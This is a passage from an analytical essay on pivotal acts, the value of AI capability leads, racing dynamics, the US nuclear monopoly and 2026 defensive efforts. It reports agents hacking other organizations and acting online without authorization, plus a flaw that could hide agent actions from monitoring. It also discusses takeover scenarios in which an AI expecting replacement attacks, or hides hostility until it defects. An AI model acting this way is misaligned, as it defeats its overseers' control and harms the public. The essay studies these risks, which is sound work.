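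The replies show that the engineer hasn't proved a pivotal act impossible. They give less reason to expect a quick one, because nobody has demonstrated that intelligence can replace most of the trial and error in an unfamiliar field. A government's support would help the most, but a developer that already had the support of the governments that matter could ask them to halt AI development. The engineer's objection is strongest against plans that rely on nanotechnology or another new physical tool, including "burn all GPUs" as Yudkowsky describes it.

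### What happens after the act

A developer that met the first four requirements would have stopped its rivals and angered most of the world's governments, and it would still have an extremely powerful AI. Yudkowsky counts the aftermath as part of the difficulty, since the people who act also have to keep the situation from collapsing immediately afterward.

They could keep the AI running to enforce the stop. But the strawberry test was about an AI that does one limited thing and then nothing else, whereas this one would have to guard the world for decades. It would have to stay aligned as technology changes and clever people look for ways around it, and the people in charge of it and their successors would have to stay trustworthy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government, which seemed to him very hard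 to do safely.

They could instead turn the AI off and leave enforcement to states. Those states would have to agree on inspections and limits they had refused before the act, while dealing with a group that had just destroyed their property. The shock might make them more willing to agree, but it might also convince each of them that it needed its own powerful AI before anyone did this again.

Either way, the stop has to last until people have solved alignment or found another way out, and the chance that it lasts falls with each year, just as a plan's chance of success falls with each step. If an arrangement has a 5% chance of collapsing in any given year, it has a 74% chance of surviving six years, 36% for twenty years, and 8% for fifty. People who expect alignment research to need a few more years could accept the six-year odds. People who want to enhance human intelligence first, which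 could take a generation, would need a much more stable arrangement. A treaty negotiated between states would have to last just as long, but its members would not start out as victims of sabotage.

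## How much time a capability lead buys

Retries, repairs and negotiations all take time, and a developer acting alone has to get that time from its lead. If its AI speeds up research, the developer gets more done each day, and if its AI is strong enough to hold rivals back, the lead lasts longer.

These benefits multiply. Suppose rivals need *L* months to catch up, the leader works *k* times as fast as an ordinary team, and its rivals keep only a fraction *r* of their usual speed. Before they arrive, the leader can do

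*kL* / *r*

months of ordinary work. A four-month lead is worth four months of work if nothing else changes. If the leader doubles its own pace and cuts its rivals' pace in half, the same lead is worth 16.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The Arbital page on pivotal acts gives an extreme example of a large *k*. In it, developers have built an AI that can make nanotechnology but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI has to work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The developers then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

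Each day outside is then 10,000 days for the researchers, or about 27 years. A century of work takes less than four days outside, and a four-month lead gives each of them more than 3,300 years.

Half a million people working for one day put in as many hours as fifty people working for 27 years, but they couldn't solve a very hard problem in that day because later ideas depend on earlier ones. This is why Yudkowsky emphasizes "unrushed serial research". Without the device, the same fifty people would work no faster than their competitors and couldn't take time to check their results. The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, but he thinks the change could by itself make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly everything of value and one that achieves nearly nothing.

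Bensinger also likes this act, mainly because thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers could track rival AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before any became dangerous. That would be more targeted than melting GPUs. In the formula, the researchers in Yudkowsky's version raise *k*, and those in Bensinger's also lower *r*.

Some work doesn't speed up just because the people doing it think faster. If a share *f* of a program has to run at ordinary speed, a program that would normally take *T* years takes

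*T* × [*f* + (1 − *f*) / *k*].

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 10% of a 20-year research program has to run at ordinary speed, that part takes two years. The uploads finish the other 18 years of work in about 16 hours, but the program still takes two years.

| Share of a 20-year program that runs at ordinary speed | Time needed at 100 times normal speed | Time needed at 10,000 times normal speed |
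|---|---|---|
| None | 73 days | 18 hours |
| 0.1% | 80 days | 8 days |
| 1% | 145 days | 74 days |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 2 years |

If a tenth of the work is slow, making the researchers a hundred times faster saves only about two months. To the uploads, waiting an hour for someone outside to answer a question would feel like almost 14 months, and a three-week training run would feel like 575 years.

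So the value of the uploads depends on what alignment research involves. If it is mostly mathematics and careful argument, the uploads might finish before a rival noticed anything. If researchers have to train AI systems and study them, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect, the speed of the chips will limit much of the program. In the 10% case, a four-month lead is 20 months too short, and the developer could finish in time only by slowing its rivals to a sixth of their normal speed.

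The act has dangers of its own. The same Arbital page lists brain scanning as a possible catastrophe, because a sufficiently detailed scan might reveal the brain's algorithms, which someone could quickly use to build a misaligned AI. The developer would therefore have to guard its scans as closely as its AI. It would also need an AI that could invent the scanner, and Yudkowsky thinks only a dangerous system can do that kind of deep work.

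### How far ahead the leaders are in 2026

Current leads are much shorter than the years MIRI wanted. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability, the ECI, and records which model has the highest score. GPT-4 held the top position for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the top position for a median of about seven weeks.

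The leading company may be more or less than seven weeks ahead. Seven weeks may be too low because a model also loses the top position when its own maker replaces it. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however small. GPT-5's 61 days in the lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher, well within the margin of error. Seven weeks may also be too high, because a rival that takes over after seven weeks could have been almost level the whole time.

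The index can date a model only from its release, so unreleased models make leads even harder to measure. OpenAI was using an internal version of GPT-6 Astra to prove theorems in August, before customers could use the model. A company might have a lead of several months that outsiders can't see, or its competitors might have equally good systems that they haven't released.

The lag of open-weight models is easier to measure, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By that comparison the lag looks about twice as long, so the four-month figure is only a rough estimate.

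For a plan to disable other people's computers, skill at cyberattacks matters more than the general score. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with older closed ones. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, the institute warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

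The gap may have stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, is six to seven months behind. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software.

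All these estimates depend on how the evaluators run the models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that standard comparisons give every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget. Developers train their models to work with more elaborate software, so the tests may miss some of what the models can do. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between the leader and its followers, by almost half according to one comparison with private benchmarks.

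A leading company in 2026 therefore probably has weeks, or at most a few months, before its closest competitor matches it. It has roughly four to seven months before anyone with enough chips can run something similar. The first period matters more if a competitor is careless, and the second if the leading companies are all careful.

The value of a four-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. The table shows how many times longer the leader's time horizon would be than its rival's, using the recent doubling time of four months and the older one of seven months.

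| Lead | Horizons double every 4 months | Horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 116 times |

With a four-month lead and the faster doubling, the leader's AI can do 32-hour tasks when its rival's can do 16-hour ones. That is useful, but it is hard to imagine one company using it to overpower the rest of the world. With a four-year lead, the leader's AI could do tasks that take a person about 33 years of full-time work, though nobody knows whether the trend would hold that long. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring much more power. Doubling it could matter enormously if that added one essential skill, such as finding hidden data centers, but hardly at all otherwise.

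### Will AI-run research widen the gap?

A short lead would become much more valuable if AI sped up the leader's research. It is unclear whether AI can cause and sustain such a speedup.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. The economists measure the strength of each link by the percentage the next quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. If the combined strength is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no people or chips. If it is less than one, AI still makes research faster, but the growth rate falls without more people and chips.

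Their estimate takes three quantities:

- The efficiency of algorithms and the total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling the effort eventually triples efficiency.
- Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score.
- The loop therefore sustains itself if those 7 points are enough to triple research effort again, which works out at about 15% more effort per point.

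The last quantity is the hardest to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, that is a gain of about 9% per point, so 7 points would less than double the effort. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

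Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower one would put the loop even further below the threshold. But they also assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they cite another estimate of ten times. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough. Research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed, though, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows what companies should measure, but we can't yet use it to tell whether an acceleration has begun.

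Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, even though the amount of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Much of that code may not have addressed the bottlenecks in research.

Chips are a likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to run their experiments on the chips it had. The uploads would have the same problem with a three-week training run. Limited chips also restrict how far a company can pull ahead of a rival that owns about as many.

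Even a real acceleration might not help with a pivotal act. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software. This "narrow acceleration", as they call it, could leave the leader years ahead at optimizing code but only months ahead at predicting how a government will react to sabotage. They warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if the feedback grows strong enough, but for now a developer can't count on its lead growing by itself.

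### How rivals catch up

Security matters more when a developer pauses than when it races. Someone who steals a model's weights immediately gains that model's abilities but may not know how to build the next one, so a developer that keeps working can pull ahead again. A developer that pauses to use its lead for safety work doesn't regain the lead this way, and if the pause lasts two years, thieves have two years to copy its model.

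Publication erodes a lead more slowly. Even a bare announcement that a method works helps rivals, because they can stop spending money on the alternatives. If a developer demonstrates a dangerous ability in order to persuade governments, as Critch and Christiano recommend, its competitors also learn that the ability is within reach.

The third route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at attacking software. That would make sense if the stronger models refuse most requests for such attacks, since the distilled model can learn only from the answers it gets. If so, a leading developer could protect its advantage in one dangerous skill by keeping that skill out of its public products, even while competitors copied everything else.

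### What a close race does to caution

The size of the gap also affects how carefully the leader behaves. In the racing model described earlier, a leader that knows its rival's capability can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also analyzes what happens when the teams know less.

Each of *n* teams gets a capability at random between 0 and μ. A team can gain up to 1 by giving up all safety, so a large μ means that skill matters more than recklessness. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The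 gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

So teams are more careful when skill matters more, when they dislike each other less and when there are fewer of them. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everything, the leader is reckless whenever the second team is close. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

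| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five does more harm here than doubling the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge where they can, build trust and share discoveries.

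In the model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because two evenly matched teams have less reason to cut corners if they don't know they are evenly matched. This is a drawback of openness, since inspections and public leaderboards also show companies how close their rivals are. But the zeros in the table depend on teams not knowing their own ability, and every leading AI company knows its own. The realistic choice is between the other two columns, private and public information, which differ only slightly. Public information can even be safer than private information when enmity is low and μ is small. Inspections can also support an agreement to stop racing, a possibility the model leaves out.

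Nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven weeks into a value in this model. But the model does show why it is a bad idea to rely on a leader's good intentions in a close race.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The best historical test of what a capability lead makes possible is the US nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years and six weeks, from the first American bomb test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet one on August 29, 1949. That is many times longer than any lead an AI company has today.

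For most of that time, the United States had few bombs, and its lead was almost over by the time it had an arsenal that might have been decisive. According to declassified figures, it had two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The military stored the early ones in pieces, and a team of several dozen people needed about two days to assemble one. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the country surrender.

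American officials also tried to use the lead to get an agreement. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and by the end of the year the plan had stalled.

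Each side's position was reasonable from its own point of view. The United States didn't want to disarm before it could check on the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its program while the Americans kept their weapons and their knowledge. A leader that offers to share power later is asking its rival to trust it when the rival is least protected. The same problem affects Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's proposals to offer adversaries a deal from a position of strength.

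Others wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Truman's government never adopted such a policy. Many Americans would have found an unprovoked attack monstrous, and even a successful one would have left the Soviet army free to march into Western Europe.

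The United States also misjudged how much time it had. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years, partly because the Americans and British had bought most of the high-grade uranium they knew about. But the Soviet Union found uranium in territory it controlled, including East Germany. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

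Soviet scientists used all three ways of catching up. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave them the American design, which their first bomb closely copied. Within days of bombing Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of its project that showed which methods had worked. The bombing proved that an atomic bomb was possible.

In the formula's terms, the monopoly gave the United States a large *L*. It didn't raise *k*, because bombs couldn't do research. Control of uranium was meant to lower *r*, much as export controls on chips are today, but it didn't hold the Soviet Union back for long.

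The comparison with AI is weakest here. A developer can copy a trained model onto every suitable chip it owns, whereas each bomb needed more plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI could also help plan an operation, find targets and design better versions of itself. A superintelligence with a four-year lead might therefore accomplish far more than the United States could with 50 bombs in storage. But an AI developer would have to spend part of its lead making sure that its system does nothing until somebody uses it, which the American government could take for granted with its bombs.

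The comparison is more useful for judging how the people in charge would act. Those in charge in the 1940s didn't know how long their lead would last, and their guesses differed by more than a decade. They also disagreed about what to do with it, and had moral and practical reasons not to attack. An AI company would probably face the same difficulties with much less time and its own government watching. This is some evidence against the idea that a leader will use its advantage decisively just because it can. The evidence is weaker for a leader that expects its rival's success to kill everyone, since few people in the 1940s expected that.

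### Pressure inside the winning group

Cederborg argues, in the post with the disputed title, that even a developer that stops all its rivals might not have as much time as it needs, because of internal time pressure.

His main scenario is more generous than the Arbital example. An AI shuts down every competing project, uploads a team of designers and lets them work for as long as they like. It keeps them calm and sane and guarantees that the final AI will have exactly the goal they choose. It leaves only the choice of goal to them, so if something pushes them to choose quickly, they could successfully build an AI with a terrible goal.

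In a later version, a man named Dave launches an AI with the approval of the UN Security Council, and the world's voters will decide the final AI's goal. Researchers have already done years of good work, and nearly all the candidate goals are excellent. One would add up everyone's preferences after scaling them so that each person's vary by the same amount, but it has a flaw nobody has noticed. An AI with this goal would create a successor that gently persuaded people to stop wanting long lives or large populations, and humanity would die out contentedly over a few dozen generations.

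As a safeguard, the designers add a simulated judge who can veto the result. But the judge is anxious, dislikes objecting, and sees that nobody in the proposed future is suffering. Dave's AI can't warn anyone because Dave built it to stay out of the discussion. Humanity's survival then depends on somebody finding the flaw before the vote. Cederborg concludes that people should start studying such goals now rather than count on having time after a pivotal act.

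He simply assumes the time pressure in this version of the story, but it could have several causes. About 60 million people die every year, and anyone who expects the final AI to cure disease will see each year of waiting as a year of preventable deaths. People who fear that the stop will collapse will want to finish before it does. Members of the group may also distrust one another. In the racing model, two factions with equal access to the same AI have no capability gap, so if they are hostile and know they are equal, neither can take any precautions without falling behind.

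The Manhattan Project gives some support to this worry. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project didn't slow down. Its leaders hurried to test the bomb before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience when the German threat disappeared. The project was still under outside pressure, because the war with Japan was a strong reason to continue, but the people involved quickly found other reasons to hurry once their original rival was gone.

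Cederborg's argument is strongest when the winning group consists of ordinary people working at normal speed. A government that gave in to public impatience after six months would have had only six months to think, whereas the fifty uploaded researchers would each have had about 190 years if they gave in after a week. If they can work together for that long, they should have enough time to find most flaws that careful thought can find.

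## Whether defense and agreement could make a decisive act unnecessary

A developer would have much less reason to stop its rivals, or to hurry once it had stopped them, if the world could survive a hostile AI that somebody else built. Yudkowsky assumes that it couldn't. He could be wrong if well-behaved AIs can protect people from the few hostile ones, or if governments see the danger and restrain developers themselves, as Critch predicted in 2022. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

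### Good AIs against bad ones

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) whether careful developers who had learned to keep an AGI under control could use their AGIs to protect everyone from the ones that careless developers might build later. He was pessimistic, partly because attack may be easier than defense and partly because careful defenders obey laws and norms that a hostile AI can ignore.

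Destroying something is usually easier than protecting it. Someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed in only one place, while the defenders have to detect the virus, design a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. An AI also doesn't eat or breathe, so it could survive an attack on crops or the air that would kill its opponents.

The law can keep defenders from fixing a flaw they know how to fix. Suppose a company's AGI discovers that thousands of hospital computers have the same flaw. The fastest remedy would be to break into them and install the repair, but that is a crime in most countries. A worm called Welchia took this approach in 2003. It entered Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's repair, but it created so much traffic that it disrupted networks. In 2021, a US court let the FBI delete backdoors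 that hackers had left on hundreds of email servers, without first asking the owners. But the FBI didn't repair the flaw that had let the hackers in, so each owner still had to install Microsoft's update.

A hostile AI can ignore the law and steal money, blackmail officials and run copies of itself on other people's computers, while a careful developer's AGI has to wait for someone to approve its next step. A defender who is convinced that this is a serious disadvantage will be tempted to break the rules too, which is how a pivotal act would start.

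Seth Herd reaches a similar conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). If developers learn to make AGIs that do what their owners want, but nobody carries out a pivotal act, he expects the number of AGIs that can improve themselves to grow until an owner uses one badly.

How bad this is depends on two rates. Suppose there are *n* such AGIs, and each has a probability *q* of turning on the world and defeating its defenses in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of disaster that year is

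1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at one in a thousand, ten AGIs create a risk of about 1% a year, a hundred about 10%, and a thousand about 63%. If *n* doubles every year while better defenses halve *q*, a 1% risk stays at about 1% a year, and disaster is almost certain eventually. But if defenders can cut *q* to a quarter of its value each year, the annual risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total risk over all years never rises much above 2%. Defense can therefore be imperfect, as long as it improves faster than the number of dangerous AIs grows.

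One of Herd's commenters thought that preventing any other AGI from taking control in the foreseeable future might be much easier than taking control of the world forever. With good enough defenses, no one would need to take control to stop another AGI from doing so.

### Why the attacker may have the harder job

Byrnes's comparison between attack and defense works best for an AI that only wants to cause damage. An AI that wants to take over and survive needs a much longer plan, because it has to keep power stations and chip factories running after defeating the people who operate them. Each additional step gives defenders another chance to stop it. If a takeover has ten stages and defenders have an independent 30% chance of stopping each one, the AI succeeds about 3% of the time.

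Hostile AIs may also attack before they are ready. According to *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might gamble on a takeover that will probably fail, since it would lose everything by waiting. Others might attack early because they overestimate themselves or misunderstand the situation. The first AIs to attack could therefore be no stronger than humanity as a whole. The essay also argues that people can describe the main routes to a takeover well enough to prepare for them. A failed early attack would be frightening but would teach defenders a lot.

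An AI that attacks because it expects its developer to replace it is also very hard to deter, since a threat to shut it down adds nothing to what it already expects. Deterrence should work better on AI owners, who can lose their companies or go to prison, but it helps only if they can tell in time that their AI has become dangerous.

Either the attackers or the defenders could have more AIs. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them, because whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run hundreds of millions of copies. Defenders could run copies too, and theirs would outnumber the attackers' as long as well-behaved AIs ran on most of the world's chips.

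But copies of one model have the same flaws. If the world's defenders were split evenly among copies of four models, and one model had been hiding its hostility, a quarter of the defenders could change sides within hours. Defense therefore depends on alignment, as a pivotal act does, but less strictly. A shared defense might survive if one of the four models were misaligned, whereas a pivotal act fails if the one AI that carries it out is misaligned.

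Resilience alone would not make a decisive act unnecessary. A country whose power grid withstands every cyberattack can still lose a war to an AI with a larger army of robots. The defenders' AIs would also have to control enough factories, weapons and money to win such a war, and governments would have to let them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked when ordinary defenses would be hopeless. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, but people can't uninvent a technology if they do.

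His main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't have banned glass, metal and batteries, and one angry person in a million would have been enough to destroy city after city.

The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes Bostrom's hypothesis that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, or solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed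 them.

AI could be a black ball even if nobody wanted to destroy anything, because a developer who believed its system was safe could cause the disaster by accident. The world would therefore have to worry about careless and mistaken developers as well as malicious ones. But frontier AI still takes enormous numbers of chips, which are far easier to track than the glass and batteries in the easy-nukes example. That example fits AI only if better algorithms eventually let small groups build dangerous systems cheaply.

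Bostrom thought the general remedy would require much more preventive policing and much stronger global governance. An international halt would establish both by agreement, while a pivotal act would have one actor impose them. Either could make it easier for someone to build a tyranny, so it matters whether the world is vulnerable, and Bostrom didn't claim that it is.

The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical of the common warning that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has never seen a data series that shows such a trend. He also worries that thinking about extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. His demand for data is reasonable for hacking, where attacks happen every day, but less useful for a danger whose first occurrence might end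 civilization.

### A head start for defenders

Cyber security is a good test of whether defenders can keep up, because attackers and defenders need the same skill, finding flaws in software. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, and an AI developer can help by giving defenders a new model before anyone else gets it.

Anthropic (2026) tried this with Project Glasswing, which it announced on April 7. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public, to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. The model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

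According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic hadn't trained the model for security work. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting on its own, another case of a dangerous ability emerging alongside useful ones. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that would have let an attacker crash almost any machine running it. OpenBSD's developers fixed that flaw, but 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed at the time of the announcement.

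Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Finding flaws had been the slow step, but now people couldn't verify, disclose and repair them fast enough.

OpenAI had the same experience with its own program, Daybreak. *Daybreak* describes defenders as overwhelmed by the number of flaws. The company started Patch the Planet to help open-source projects repair what AI finds, and more than 30 joined, including the programming language Python and the widely used download tool cURL. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said in the spring that its Codex Security tool had helped repair more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's engineers later used a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google repaired,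 and three critical ones in a popular database.

The companies reported these counts themselves, and they have products to sell. The counts of flaws and repairs also come from different programs, so they can't be combined into a success rate. Even so, finding a 27-year-old flaw and getting it repaired makes the world a little safer.

A repair also has to reach the people who use the software. While testing its own defenses in the fall of 2026, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in many popular web programs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had already corrected the flaw in February without realizing that it was dangerous. They had not released a new version, so the correction protected almost nobody for months.

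Small chances of failure add up in defense, as they do in a long plan. If a program has ten serious flaws, and defenders have a 90% chance of repairing each one before attackers find it, they have only a 35% chance of repairing all ten in time.

| Chance of repairing each flaw in time | One program with ten flaws is fully repaired | An attacker gets through three such programs in a row |
|---|---|---|
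| 80% | 11% | 71% |
| 90% | 35% | 28% |
| 99% | 90% | Less than 0.1% |

The last column assumes the attacker can exploit any remaining flaw but has to break through three separate programs to reach anything valuable. Such layers help far more when each is already good, and much less if all three programs share a component such as Brotli.

Open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber skill, so defenders who got Mythos Preview in April could expect attackers to have something similar between August and November. That is enough time for Apple or Google to find and repair many flaws, but perhaps not for a small hospital that updates its computers once a year. OpenAI concedes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that too many defenders still lack access to the best models, and describes repairing flaws before attackers use them as the harder problem.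 It has since promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to recipients including state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic is also shifting its help from finding flaws to getting fixes installed. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* warns that attacks could become much more frequent if other developers release models of this kind without safeguards.

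A careful company can choose who gets early access to its own model but not to its rivals' models, so early access works as long as the careful companies are ahead. It gives the public a direct benefit from their lead without sabotage. This is one of the better uses of a lead of only a few months.

Cyber security also favors defenders about as much as any field does. They can copy a repair to a billion machines at almost no cost, and a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. Nobody can update people's lungs this way to resist an engineered disease. If defenders fall behind even in software, there is little reason to expect them to do better against engineered diseases, but success in software would be much weaker evidence that they could stop those diseases.

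### What the companies did

Since July 2026, AI companies have unintentionally demonstrated the danger to the public. An agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies too. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly and, according to The Straits Times, told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

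Critch expected evidence like this to bring influential outsiders into the effort to make AI safe, but the companies themselves reacted first. OpenAI paused training in September after another model used the internet without authorization. Before resuming on October 1, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

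In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and on November 30 he made a more specific promise. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, an idea others in the industry immediately attacked.

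By delaying six weeks, Anthropic risks giving up most of a normal lead, since the most capable model on Epoch AI's index has typically kept its place for about seven weeks. But Anthropic can shorten the delay whenever it likes, and its rivals haven't promised to wait.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also wanted shared standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones. A day later, Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify. Nothing in the announcement shows that Ergo is especially dangerous. But once people have downloaded it, neither Amazon nor a government that later decided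 to limit such models could take it back.

Anthropic also promised to let outsiders check what it does. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun to get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those.

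This is much better than relying on a company's word, and the terms improved during the negotiations. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. But both companies still choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which makes Accenture look more like a business partner than an inspector. Even METR can only publish what it finds and has no power to stop a training run.

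### What Washington did

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

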